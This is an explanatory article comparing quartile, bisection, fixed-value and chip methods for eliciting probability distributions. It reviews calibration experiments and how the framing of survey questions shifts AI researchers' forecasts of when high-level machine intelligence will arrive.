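# Asking AI experts for dates: quartile, bisection and chip methods of eliciting probability distributions

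## How do the quartile, bisection and chip methods work?

Expert elicitation turns what a person knows about an uncertain quantity into a probability distribution, which describes how likely each possible value is. Statisticians and engineers use it where hard data are scarce. In surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers about when some milestone will arrive, the uncertain quantity is a date. One such milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

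Asking each researcher for one date is the simplest approach, but it doesn't show how uncertain they are. Of two people who both answer 2040, one might be astonished if HLMI came before 2035 or after 2045, while the other takes 2030 and 2080 quite seriously. Dstl's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, gives the example of two experts who both estimate a proportion at 0.5. One puts half of the probability between 0.45 and 0.60, the other between 0.30 and 0.75. A client who receives only the figure 0.5 cannot tell them apart, and may base an important decision on little more than a guess.

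### Points on a curve

A survey needs a cumulative distribution from each person. This curve gives, for each date t, the probability F(t) that the event has happened by then. It starts near zero and never falls as the dates get later. Fractiles (or quantiles) are the dates at which the curve reaches given probabilities. The 50% fractile, called the median, is the date by which the person gives the event an even chance of having happened, and the 25% and 75% fractiles are the lower and upper quartiles. Quartiles that lie close together indicate a confident forecaster, though not necessarily an accurate one.

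Experts can't state a whole probability curve, so researchers collect a few points and estimate the rest. Each point pairs a date with a probability, and the researchers can set either one. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they set the probabilities and respondents supply the dates. Müller and Bostrom's survey, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), used this framing, asking "By what year would you see a (10% / 50% / 90%) probability" of HLMI, as they defined it. In the fixed-years framing, which elicitation research calls the fixed-value method, researchers set the dates and respondents supply the probabilities. The 2016 and 2019 surveys behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used this framing with dates 10, 20 and 40 years ahead.

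Someone with a complete, settled probability distribution in mind would give consistent answers whether asked for the date that matches a probability or the probability that matches a date. Most people work out their answers on the spot, and AI researchers' dates do change depending on which way the question is asked.

The techniques are much older than the AI surveys. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) traces the field to the 1960s. In 1973 Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein wrote an interviewing manual for a private client of the Californian institute now named SRI International. They worked in decision analysis, the formal study of choices under uncertainty, and called the task "probability encoding" in their article *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (1975). The chip method came later, from a 1987 work by Gore cited in *A Comparison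 of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020). Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, then at the University of Sheffield, gathered these methods into the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a package of templates, guidance and software for people who wanted to run elicitations but had little training or support. The software is still in use, with a new version in April 2026.

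### Splitting the range

An invented respondent makes the methods easier to compare. She is a machine-learning researcher who is asked at the start of 2027 when HLMI will arrive. When she gives a year, she means the end of that year.

SHELF's individual methods all begin with the limits of what the expert finds plausible. In Dstl's script for a trial session, the expert gives "the highest and lowest values that you think it could possibly be". Ren, Oakley and Stevens (2017), in *Incorporating genuine prior information about between-study heterogeneity*, ask an expert for "a maximum plausible value" and explain that anything beyond it should seem "too implausible to be contemplated". O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, says it makes little difference whether the expert treats the limits as a 95% or a 99% range. Starting with the limits is meant to make people think about the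 whole range before they settle on a favourite value, since they otherwise tend to give distributions that are too narrow (overprecision). O'Hagan also has the facilitator, who runs the session, test the limits by asking the expert to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside them. If her reaction is milder than "that report must be wrong", the limits should move outwards. The invented respondent writes down 2027 and 2096 as her limits.

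The interviewer next finds the median by bisection. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) presents this as a betting game. The respondent has a single chip and wins an imaginary $1,000 if she places it on the interval that contains the true value. The interviewer asks whether she would rather bet on HLMI by 2050 or after 2050, and she chooses by 2050. When the dividing date is 2035, she chooses the later interval. The interviewer moves the date back and forth until she no longer cares which side she bets on. This happens at 2040, which is her median.

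The interviewer repeats the game on each half to find the quartiles. Considering only the years up to 2040, she is indifferent between a bet on arrival by 2033 and a bet on 2034 to 2040, so her lower quartile is 2033. She splits the later years at 2055, which is her upper quartile. As a check, the interviewer then offers her a choice between a bet on 2034 to 2055 and a bet on everything outside that range, which should each have a 50% probability. If she prefers one of them, her three dates are inconsistent and she has to revise at least one.

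A questioner can also skip the bets and ask for the three dates directly, and many writers use "quartile method" and "bisection" interchangeably. In MATCH's *Uncertainty Elicitation Tool*, which runs on an early version of SHELF's code, the expert drags a divider until the coloured sections on either side seem equally probable. In January 2011, Dstl tried bisection on four analysts, asking them for the road distance from Wembley Stadium to Old Trafford. The analysts struggled at first to understand what a quartile was. To avoid this confusion, the guide rewords the question, much as the older manual does, and asks where the divider must be for the expert to be equally happy to bet £10 on either side.

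Dstl's advice on the median is less sound. To avoid confusing the expert, the guide recommends asking for the "most likely" value. This is the same as the median when a distribution is symmetric, but forecasts of AI dates usually have a long tail of late years. The invented respondent thinks the coming decade is more likely than any later one, so she could easily answer 2032 if asked for the most likely date. A survey that recorded this as her median would be eight years too early.

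Early users of bisection knew that errors accumulate, because each answer builds on the one before. Staël von Holstein and Matheson thought it seldom worthwhile to go on splitting after the quartiles. They also found that people reach their quartiles by adjusting from the median and do not adjust far enough. This is an example of anchoring, in which a number already in mind pulls later answers towards it. For that reason, the manual keeps bisection mainly for checking answers obtained in other ways. SHELF keeps it as a main method and relies on the order of the questions to limit anchoring. The respondent names a lower and an upper limit before the median, and O'Hagan expects the pulls of those limits roughly to cancel. His expectation rests on how anchoring ought to work and needs experiments to back it.

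The tertile method asks for two dates that divide the range into three equally likely parts. In the betting version, the respondent ranks the parts from most to least likely, and the interviewer narrows the most likely one and widens the others until the respondent has no preference about which to bet on. The invented respondent's tertiles are about 2036 and 2050 if her probability is spread evenly between her quartiles.

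### Probabilities at set dates

The interviewer can instead choose the dates and ask for probabilities. For example, the interviewer asks how probable it is that HLMI arrives by the end of 2036, 2046 and 2066, and the respondent answers 35%, 60% and 85%. The interviewer only needs to check that her probabilities do not fall for later dates.

Staël von Holstein and Matheson preferred to name a date and ask for a probability, because each question then concerns one event, whereas a person asked for a date must consider a whole series of them. Since they distrusted numbers that people give without much thought, they used a probability wheel, a disk with an orange and a blue sector and a fixed pointer. The subject says whether the event is more or less likely than the pointer landing on orange. The interviewer starts with an orange sector that is clearly too small, then tries one that is clearly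 too large, and adjusts the size until the subject cannot choose between the two. The orange share of the disk is then the subject's probability for the event. After collecting five to ten such points in no particular order, the interviewer plots them as a cumulative distribution and looks for gaps and contradictions.

In a hybrid method, the respondent gives the median and a formula sets the other two dates. In Dstl's version, with lower limit L, median m and upper limit U, the respondent gives the probability below (2m + L)/3 and the probability above (2m + U)/3, the points a third of the way from the median to each limit. For the invented respondent, these points fall near 2035 and 2059. She would give a probability of a little under a third to dates before the first point and a little over a fifth to dates after the second.

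### Chips in intervals

In the chip method, also known as roulette or trial roulette, the expert distributes chips across intervals instead of answering questions about single points. The facilitator divides the plausible range into intervals, or bins, usually about ten of equal width, and gives the expert a set number of chips. Dstl suggests 10 to 20 chips. With 20 chips, each represents a probability of 5%, so in an example from Ren and colleagues, an expert who puts five chips in a bin gives it a probability of 5/20.

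The invented respondent receives 20 chips and seven ten-year bins, and places them like this:

| Years | Chips | Probability | Cumulative probability at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2036 | 7 | 35% | 35% |
| 2037–2046 | 5 | 25% | 60% |
| 2047–2056 | 3 | 15% | 75% |
| 2057–2066 | 2 | 10% | 85% |
| 2067–2076 | 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 2077–2086 | 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 2087–2096 | 1 | 5% | 100% |

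Her median is in the second bin, because the curve rises from 35% to 60% over that bin. Getting a date requires an assumption about how the curve rises within the bin. The usual simple assumption is a straight line, which spreads the bin's 25% evenly over its ten years. Reaching 50% takes another 15 points, and 15/25 of ten years is six years, so the median is the end of 2042, compared with 2040 by bisection.

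She has not changed her mind. Her quartiles imply about 36% by 2036 and 60% by 2046, which matches her chips to the nearest chip. Her median moves two years later because she thinks the early part of that decade is likelier than the late part, and five chips in one bin can't show this. Drawing a straight line across the bin gives only 45% by 2040, but she told the interviewer 50%. Her other quartiles move less, the lower one to early 2034 and the upper one to the end of 2056.

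Narrower bins and more chips would recover some of the lost detail, but *Trial Roulette* (Rakow, O'Hagan and Buck, 2006) found that people tend to give a range of values more probability when the grid divides it into more bins. The chips give less detail than quartiles in the middle of her distribution but more about the latest dates. Bisection left 25% of her probability after 2055 without showing how it was distributed, whereas the chips spread it over four decades.

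Practitioners disagree about which to use. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017), written by drug developers who have tried both, prefers chips because experts find them more intuitive. SHELF's guidance recommends quartiles or tertiles. O'Hagan worries that people spread chips too evenly across the bins, or arrange them into a pleasing shape without thinking hard about the probabilities.

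### Late dates and "never"

Dates pose a problem that proportions and road distances do not, because an AI milestone cannot arrive before the present but could arrive arbitrarily late. A proportion cannot exceed 1, and the drive to Old Trafford has a definite length. Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year from 2012 to 5000. Across all their respondents, the mean answer was 14 years later than the median for the 10% date (2036 against 2022) and 108 years later for the 90% date (2183 against 2075). A few very late answers raise the mean, and no very early answers can offset them.

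The milestone may also never arrive. Müller and Bostrom offered a "never" box beside the menu of years, and a respondent may need it even if she thinks HLMI likely. Let p be the probability that the event ever happens, and let G(t) be the cumulative distribution on the assumption that it does. The full curve is then

F(t) = p × G(t),

which levels off at p and goes no higher. The date for a probability q is the one at which G(t) = q/p, and if q is larger than p there is no such date.

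Suppose the invented respondent gave her dates assuming that HLMI eventually arrives, and separately puts the chance of "never" at 15%, so p is 0.85. Her median is then the year when G(t) = 0.5/0.85, or about 59%, which moves it from 2040 to about 2046. Her upper quartile moves from 2055 to about 2073. She has no 90% date, because G(t) would have to reach 106%. If a form requires a year for 90%, she will still give one, but it will mean very little.

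Each method can allow for the possibility that the event never happens, if the designer thinks of it. In bisection, the bet on the later side has to read "after 2040, or never". Chips need an extra bin for everything beyond the last date; the invented respondent had none, so she had to place every chip by 2096. Questions with set dates work best, because she can say 85% by 2066 without splitting the remainder between "late" and "never". A more thorough approach is to ask whether the event will ever happen before asking when. SHELF has a general-purpose app that takes probabilities for a discrete variable and then a separate distribution for each of its outcomes, and "ever or never" could be that variable.

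### A SHELF session

In a full SHELF session, these questions take up only part of the day. O'Hagan describes a workshop he ran in July 2014 for a British Department of Health project, on how much the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. Five experts attended (he recommends four to eight). They spent the morning on training, a practice elicitation and a dossier of the evidence, and began estimating the quantity itself at 2:15 pm. Each expert wrote down limits, a median and quartiles in private, so that nobody could follow a senior colleague's lead.

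The software then fits a smooth curve to each person's answers. Dstl has the facilitator show the expert the curve, point out its 5% and 95% fractiles, and ask why the true value is unlikely to be that low or that high. An expert who cannot defend those values changes her answers. This step catches mistakes. For example, a bell-shaped normal curve fitted to the invented respondent's quartiles would give roughly a one in six chance that HLMI had arrived before 2027, which she would immediately reject.

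Once everyone is content, the facilitator reveals all the judgements and the group argues over the differences. The facilitator then asks what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after seeing the individual judgements and listening to the discussion, so the experts don't have to agree fully themselves. O'Hagan reports that in his experience experts have always settled on a distribution for this observer. He designed the method and chaired the meetings, so his report is good evidence that the question gets a group to an answer, but weaker evidence that the answer is right.

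For this group stage, SHELF offers a method in which the facilitator picks three values and the experts agree on a probability for each. The facilitator chooses the lowest and highest values so that the group will probably give a 20% to 30% chance that the true value is below the lowest, and a similar chance that it is above the highest. The middle value should draw an answer near 40% or 60%, because experts settle on 50% too easily. In the 2014 workshop, the experts agreed on a probability of 0.2 that the illness rate would rise by more than 4%. O'Hagan recommends changing methods between the two rounds, because experts who have each named a median will haggle over a compromise. Not everyone follows this advice. For the European Food Safety Authority's *Dietary reference values for sodium*, experts placed 20 chips individually and then built a histogram as a group.

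SHELF does not allow the set-values method in the private round, because the facilitator's numbers would act as anchors. O'Hagan has tested this effect on people attending his courses. About 90 people answered each version of a question about the number of Muslims in the 2011 census of England and Wales. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both "more than 8 million" and "more than 2 million" than those asked about 2 million first. After an hour of group discussion, people have heard so many figures that three more should do little harm. A researcher who fills in a fixed-years survey alone has had no such discussion, so the dates in the question may be the first ones she considers.

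## Which method gives more accurate distributions?

An accurate distribution can mean one that matches what the person believes or one that matches the world. Most experiments test the second. Researchers ask for distributions of quantities whose true values they know or will soon learn, such as the population of Canada or tomorrow's high temperature, and count how often the truth falls inside the stated ranges. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed the early experiments using two such counts. The interquartile index is the percentage of true values that fall between people's quartiles, and it should be 50. The surprise index is the percentage that fall outside the most extreme fractiles, and it should be 2 if those are the 1% and 99% fractiles.

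Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, can only be measured over many questions. Even 20 are too few to judge one person, because a perfectly calibrated person could easily have anywhere from 6 to 14 of the true values fall between their quartiles. Researchers therefore pool the answers of many people. If they pool over only a few questions, one shared misconception can look like hundreds of separate errors. Good calibration does not prove knowledge, because a person could get exactly 50% of the true values between their quartiles by giving absurdly wide ranges for half the questions and absurdly narrow ones for the rest.

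### Ranges that are too narrow

People's ranges miss the truth far too often. *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (Alpert and Raiffa 2013, first circulated as a draft in 1969) describes experiments on Harvard students. In one group, 46% of true values fell outside the 1% and 99% fractiles. Another group gave limits that were meant to have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a miss at each end, and 40% of true values still fell outside. For students who named the minimum and maximum possible values, 47% did. SHELF sessions begin with a question much like that last one, so the facilitator's challenge to the limits has to correct a lot of overconfidence.

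Feedback improved accuracy. After new groups had answered ten questions, Alpert and Raiffa showed them how they had done and urged them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" In two of those groups, surprises fell from 39% to 23%, and the share of true values between the quartiles rose from 33% to 44%.

Checking answers for consistency can make distributions less accurate. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Hession and McCarthy, who urged 37 graduate students to make sure that half of their probability lay between their quartiles. Most of the students who changed their answers moved the quartiles closer together, and only 25% of true values fell between the final quartiles. Pitz later offered six people bets based on their own tertiles, and they strongly preferred to bet on the middle third, which people usually make too narrow already. The bet that ended the invented respondent's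 interview is the same kind of check, and it could easily make her more overprecise.

There is also some evidence against SHELF's order of questions, which starts with the limits. Selvidge asked people for quartiles and for 1% and 99% fractiles. The true answer fell outside the 1% to 99% range 8% of the time when the quartiles came first and 16% when the extremes came first. Her questions were easy and concerned the preferences of fellow respondents, and she had no facilitator to challenge anyone's limits. Still, O'Hagan's case for starting with the limits needs support from an experiment with the opposite result.

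### Fixed values against fixed probabilities

A 1975 experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards, which Lichtenstein and colleagues also summarise, gave the most striking result in favour of fixed values. Students gave distributions for 20 quantities, with seven to nine students using each form of question. Some were given probabilities and supplied the matching values. Others were given five values for each quantity and judged probabilities, such as the probability that Canada had more than 25 million people in 1973. The experimenters also tried odds in place of probabilities.

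| What the students supplied | True values between the quartiles (ideal 50%) | True values outside the 1% and 99% fractiles (ideal 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Values at set probabilities | 42% | 34% |
| Values at set odds | 53% | 24% |
| Probabilities at set values | 57% | 5% |
| Odds at set values | 47% | 5% |
| Odds at set values, on a logarithmic scale | 31% | 20% |

Giving students the values cut surprises from 34% to 5%, but it barely improved accuracy in the middle of the distribution, where students who supplied values were 8 points below the ideal and those who supplied probabilities were 7 points above it. Students may also have inferred the rough size of the answer from the five values. A student who reads "25 million" learns that the population of Canada is probably not 2 million or 200 million.

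Pitz got the same ranking from 44 college students who used both methods. Murphy and Winkler got the opposite from weather forecasters predicting the next day's high temperature. The five who gave fractiles were better calibrated than the four who gave probabilities for fixed intervals. Nine forecasters are too few to settle the question, but those who gave fractiles did very well, with 45% of temperatures falling between their quartiles in one experiment and 54% in the other. Fixed intervals can also give poor results. Staël von Holstein, who later co-wrote the encoding manual, had 28 people forecast temperature and rainfall that way, and Lichtenstein and colleagues estimated that only 27% of the true values fell between the quartiles.

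Later experiments found smaller differences. Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, compared questions that fixed the value with questions that fixed the probability on a probability wheel. They report a "slight but consistent superiority" for fixed values. Fixed-value questions did better on monotonicity (cumulative probabilities should never fall as the value rises) and gave more accurate and precise fractiles. They were also slightly faster, and most participants preferred them.

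Hora, Hora and Dodd (1992), in *Assessment of probability distributions for continuous random variables*, studied scientists and engineers taking part in a formal risk assessment of nuclear power stations. After some training in elicitation, these experts gave distributions for almanac quantities by bisection and by fixed values. The two methods performed similarly, but bisection was slightly better calibrated.

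The two experiments favored different methods, each by a small margin. They also compared different things. Abbas and colleagues scored the answers on several measures and used a wheel for the fixed probabilities, whereas Hora and colleagues scored calibration and used bisection. Hora and colleagues attributed the contrast with the stronger earlier results to how researchers had obtained the distributions' end points. That fits the 1975 figures, where nearly all of the advantage was at the ends.

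Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, say it is unclear whether fixed intervals or fractiles better capture what experts believe. They recommend fixed intervals because people find them easier, but mainly for quantities with natural limits, such as shares of a total. If a quantity has no upper limit, as with AI dates, they would first ask the expert to set one, or use fractiles instead.

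### Judging a range instead of producing one

Anchoring could explain why fixed values help at the extremes. A person asked for a fractile anchors on her best guess, which narrows her range. A person asked for a probability may instead start from 50% and move too little, which leaves her underconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues give this explanation but note that it doesn't fit Pitz's finding of overconfidence even when he supplied the value.

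Juslin, Winman and others asked people to judge existing ranges. When one group produces ranges meant to have a 90% chance of containing the truth, a second group estimates that chance at less than 90%. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) review this work in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*.

The way people draw on memory could produce such a gap, even if their memories are accurate. Suppose someone recalls four comparable cases that are a fair sample of all such cases. The share of the four that exceed a given value is a rough estimate of the true share, but it is right on average. The range from the smallest to the largest is too narrow, because a fifth case would fall outside it 40% of the time. Even with nine cases, a tenth would fall outside 20% of the time. Someone who gives that range as nearly certain will therefore be overprecise.

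In 2004 Winman, Hansson and Juslin turned the finding into a procedure. A person sees a range and estimates the probability that it contains the answer. The next range is narrower if the estimate is above the target probability and wider if it is below, and this continues until the estimate matches the target. The final ranges were less prone to being too narrow than ranges people produced directly, but the same people went back to narrow ranges as soon as the format changed.

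Haran and colleagues had people assign a probability to every interval across the range of possible answers, which is close to the chip method but with percentages instead of chips. In one experiment, 103 people in Pittsburgh forecast the city's high temperature a month ahead in three formats. Their 90% ranges contained the true temperature 74% of the time, whether they stated a range directly or gave 5% and 95% fractiles. Ranges computed from their interval probabilities contained it 88% of the time. In a second experiment, 116 people forecast the temperature in Washington, DC, and the ranges contained the true temperature 29% of the time when stated directly and 74% of the time when computed from interval probabilities.

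These hit rates are less reliable than they look, because each experiment covered one city at one time of year. The true temperatures in Pittsburgh all lay between 67°F and 73°F, so the experiment was almost the same as asking a single question 103 times. The midpoints of the ranges were no closer to the true values than with the other formats.

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that people assign some probability to an interval just because it is listed, even when they think the outcome is impossible. They ran ten preregistered studies in which participants made a prediction and some also assigned probabilities to a full set of intervals. Everyone then rated their confidence in the same way. In most of the studies that allowed the comparison, filling in the intervals gave wider ranges than stating a range directly.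 But it never reliably reduced people's confidence, and it usually increased it.

One of the studies asked 583 American football fans how many points a team would score. Their predictions came within five points of the result 38% of the time, but on average they put the chance of this at about 60%. Fans who had filled in the intervals gave a chance about four percentage points higher than fans who had only made a prediction. In another study, with 1,816 people, filling in the intervals raised confidence whether people did it before or after making their prediction.

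If bins lead people to record wider ranges, whoever drew the bins has supplied part of the width, and nothing ensures that it is the right amount. A survey designer who cares only about the recorded distribution might still count the wider ranges as an improvement if they contain the truth more often, however confident respondents feel.

### Chips in practice

Experience in drug development favours chips for a different reason. The pharmaceutical company GSK used formal elicitation for more than 30 studies in 2015 and 2016. Its statisticians started with quartile questions, but *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* reports that some experts' answers produced U-shaped distributions that "did not in any way represent their beliefs". Training reduced the problem but did not end it, which was part of the reason GSK moved to chips.

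Respondents giving quartiles can easily produce a U-shaped distribution by accident. Suppose the invented respondent, whose limits are 2027 and 2096, takes "lower quartile" and "upper quartile" to mean a rather early date and a rather late one, and answers 2030 and 2085. She has put 25% of her probability in the first four years, or more than six percentage points a year. The next 55 years get less than one point a year, and the last eleven get more than two. With the chip method, she would have had to stack chips high at both ends herself, and would probably have noticed the U shape.

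GSK's experience concerns how faithfully the distributions represented experts' beliefs. Nobody checked whether the chip distributions included the true value more often than the quartile ones would have. Experts who had seen many bell curves in statistics courses also often thought their chips had to form one, so the facilitators showed lopsided examples during training.

A more serious weakness is partition dependence, meaning that the grid influences the probabilities people give. Haran and colleagues saw this in their Washington experiment, where they varied both the total range and the number of intervals. The width of people's answers changed with both, but the size of the intervals seems to have been the cause. Two groups with 10°F intervals gave almost identical widths, 33.4°F and 33.5°F, although one group's range was twice as long as the other's. Part of the effect is arithmetic,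 since someone who is sure of the temperature to within five degrees can't show it if the intervals are 20 degrees wide.

With dates, partition dependence could shift the median of a distribution as well as its width. If a respondent with no firm view spreads 20 chips as evenly as she can over ten-year bins from 2027 to 2096, her median is around the end of 2061. Adding three more bins, up to 2126, moves it to about the end of 2076. Most AI researchers have firmer views, but the extra bins will still shift the median of anyone partly drawn towards an even spread, though by less.

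Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, consider quantile questions less open to this kind of influence. But of the 41 clinical-trial publications they reviewed, they cite 16 for the chip method and two for quantiles. Only 22 of the 41 reported any training for the experts. The review covers how researchers conduct elicitations, not how well the results perform, so it does not show that chips are accurate. Evidence on performance is scarce partly because it is expensive to collect. Mikkola and colleagues point out that a proper test requires recruiting senior experts for complex tasks on unfamiliar systems, and recruiting many of them because individuals differ so much.

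### From almanac questions to AI dates

The people in these experiments had some advantages over AI researchers filling in a survey. The engineers in Hora and colleagues' experiment had training, and weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right, whereas nobody has had feedback on a forecast of HLMI.

Forecasts also get worse with distance. In a simulated factory described by Lichtenstein and colleagues, 32 graduate students forecast events one, two or three "days" ahead. Surprises rose from 7% at one day to 24% at two and 32% at three. People are overprecise even when they have good data. Brown asked 31 people to forecast 14 quantities, including the American consumer price index, and gave them years of past figures for each. The truth fell outside their 1% and 99% fractiles 42% of the time. On 11 of the questions, they would have had no surprises if they had copied the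 lowest and highest past values. HLMI has no past values to copy, so researchers' ranges for it are likely to be too narrow, whatever the method.

Hora and colleagues saw signs that logarithmic scales, on which equal steps multiply a quantity instead of adding to it, improve calibration. This minor finding may carry over well to forecasts of AI dates. The 2016 and 2019 AI surveys used dates 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, which are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, unlike ten-year bins.

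The main obstacle to applying these experiments to AI surveys is that they mostly measure the width of people's ranges. Across 20 unrelated quantities, a person will guess too high on some and too low on others, and wider ranges will contain the true value more often in both cases. In a survey about HLMI, everyone is forecasting the same event, so a question format that shifts all the answers in one direction also shifts the published median. When the two framings give AI researchers different medians, a lower surprise index for fixed values on almanac questions is no reason to think the fixed-years median is the better forecast.

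## How far does the form of the question move AI researchers' dates?

Surveys of AI researchers have usually fixed either the probabilities or the dates and asked for the other. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to give the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and 170 responded. Two ticked "never" for the 10% date, seven for the 50% date and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% date. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages, which makes the published dates too early. Their median for 90%, 2075, is the middle of the roughly 142 dates given. If "never" counted as later than any year, the median would move to about the 60th percentile of those dates.

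No large survey of AI researchers appears to have used bisection or chips, though two smaller exercises came close. In one, at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 123 participants each picked one interval for when machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, which amounts to placing a single chip. "More than 50 years" and "never" each got 50 votes, according to the results reprinted by Müller and Bostrom. Because each person placed only one chip, the results show how participants' opinions differed but not how unsure each participant was.

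In 2020, users of the online forum LessWrong posted whole distributions using Elicit, a tool from the research organisation Ought. *Forecasting thread AI timelines* asked them to enter the limits of an interval and its probability, so they chose their own bins and typed percentages instead of placing chips. *Reflections on AI timelines forecasting thread* reports that 14 users shared their timelines. They were volunteers who could read one another's forecasts, and nobody compared their bins with another format.

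The best evidence on the form of the question comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led since 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) explain in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that respondents to recent surveys on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had been given probabilities and asked for dates, while psychologists who study forecasting gave people dates and asked for probabilities. Grace's team found "no clear guidance" on which method was more accurate, so they used both, assigning each respondent to one.

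AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *FAQ* lists the 2024 results as "coming soon", and the 2023 results seem to be the latest published. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the 2023 results in full in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2025. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of the authors contacted from six leading publication venues. Each answer about a milestone's timing consisted of three date-probability pairs. A random half of respondents gave dates for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave probabilities for set dates. Each respondent kept the same framing throughout. The set dates were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead for HLMI, and 10, 20 and 50 years ahead for other milestones. This discrepancy was introduced by mistake in an earlier survey and kept for consistency.

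### Seventeen years or thirty-four

In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2040, while the fixed-years group gave it a 50% chance by 2057. Pooling the two groups' answers gives the headline date of 2047. The 17-year gap between the groups is larger than the 13-year shift in the headline date since the 2022 survey, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

Those figures come from fitted and averaged curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers, which show the gap just as clearly. In the fixed-years group, the median answers were a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40.

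| Chance of HLMI | Median date, fixed probabilities | Date at which the median answer reached this chance, fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 40 years |
| 90% | 50 years | beyond 40 years |

Researchers who were given dates and asked for probabilities put both the 10% and 50% points twice as far away as those who were given probabilities and asked for dates. In each group, the 50% date is four times as far away as the 10% date, so the whole curve moved later without becoming wider in proportion. The laboratory experiments mostly found differences in width, and overprecision (giving too narrow a range) in one form of the question would not produce this shift.

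The effect also appears for nearer milestones. For retail salespeople, the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2043, while about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% date at 2043 or earlier.

Earlier surveys found a gap in the same direction. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues used a regression to estimate how the framing and respondents' backgrounds affected the logarithm of the median wait for HLMI. The coefficient for fixed probabilities was −0.34 (p = 0.04), which corresponds to a wait about 29% shorter than under fixed years. Where respondents had studied made a larger difference that year. The forecast was 30 years for those with undergraduate degrees from Asia and 74 years for those with degrees from North America. Grace and colleagues report that fixed years produced later dates in 2022 too, but they don't give separate figures.

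The 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* asked 289 researchers about a slightly easier milestone, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human. The predicted waits were about 43% shorter with the fixed-probabilities question. The paper gives the figure as 57%, but its coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale. According to the paper, anyone citing this result should mention that it is not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons made. The result would be weak evidence on its own, but the larger 2023 survey found an even bigger gap.

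The framing can affect whether a change of opinion shows up. The 2019 survey recontacted respondents from the 2016 survey, and 49 of them answered the HLMI question with the same framing both times. Answers changed significantly under fixed years (p = 0.03) but not under fixed probabilities (p = 0.86).

### Why do set dates give later answers?

Nobody has established the cause, and *Forecasting AI Progress* leaves it to future research. The explanations below are all conjecture, although the published figures are evidence against some of them.

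Respondents may anchor on the dates they see. If a form mentions 10, 20 and 40 years, they may take these as sensible times to consider, and someone who would have said "eight years" unprompted may give a later date. The surveys accidentally tested this by changing the dates they used for narrow milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel. The 2016 survey used dates 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the 2019 survey used dates 1, 5 and 10 years ahead. Forecasts for 13 of the 18 shared milestones were earlier in 2019, by almost 25 years for the bestseller, although the 2019 wording was more demanding. The 2022 and 2023 surveys went back to the distant dates, and 15 of 18 forecasts were later than in 2016.

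Researchers may have become more optimistic by 2019 and then less so, but anchoring could produce the same pattern even if their views didn't change. Some recontacted respondents gave dates for set probabilities, so the anchors they saw stayed the same. Their milestone dates were slightly later in 2019 than in 2016. This supports anchoring on dates but doesn't prove it, because the surveys also differed in their respondents and definitions.

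Anchoring on probabilities fits less well. In one version, from the laboratory research, people asked for a probability start from 50% and move too little. Straight lines between the fixed-probabilities medians imply chances of about 23%, 50% and 77% at 10, 20 and 40 years, while the fixed-years medians were 10%, 30% and 50%. Only the 40-year answer is closer to 50%, and the 10-year answer is much further away. In another version, people who supply dates think first of the 10% date and then move too little for the later ones. That could make their 50% date too early, but it would not explain why their 10% date is already half the other group's.

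Rounding small chances down to 0% would also make fixed-years forecasts later. At least 15% of respondents gave HLMI no chance at all within 10 years, and some of them may have meant 2% or 3%. But the effect on the average is small. Fewer than half of respondents can have answered 0%, because the median was 10%, so even if everyone who did had meant 4%, the average would rise by less than two percentage points. Rounding also can't explain why the median answer at 20 years was 30% instead of 50%. People round up too. More than a quarter gave a 100% chance that retail sales would be automatable within 50 years.

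Respondents can also express doubt that HLMI will ever come more easily when the question fixes the years, because they can give even the last year a probability of, say, only 60%. Those asked for a 90% date could type "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100,000,000 years, but very few seem to have done so. The mean answer for the 90% date was about 457,000 years, which four such entries among 875 would produce. That would be 0.5% of respondents, compared with 16.5% in Müller and Bostrom's survey, which had a "never" box to tick and a less demanding definition of HLMI. Many ESPAI respondents with real doubts probably gave a date instead of typing "never".

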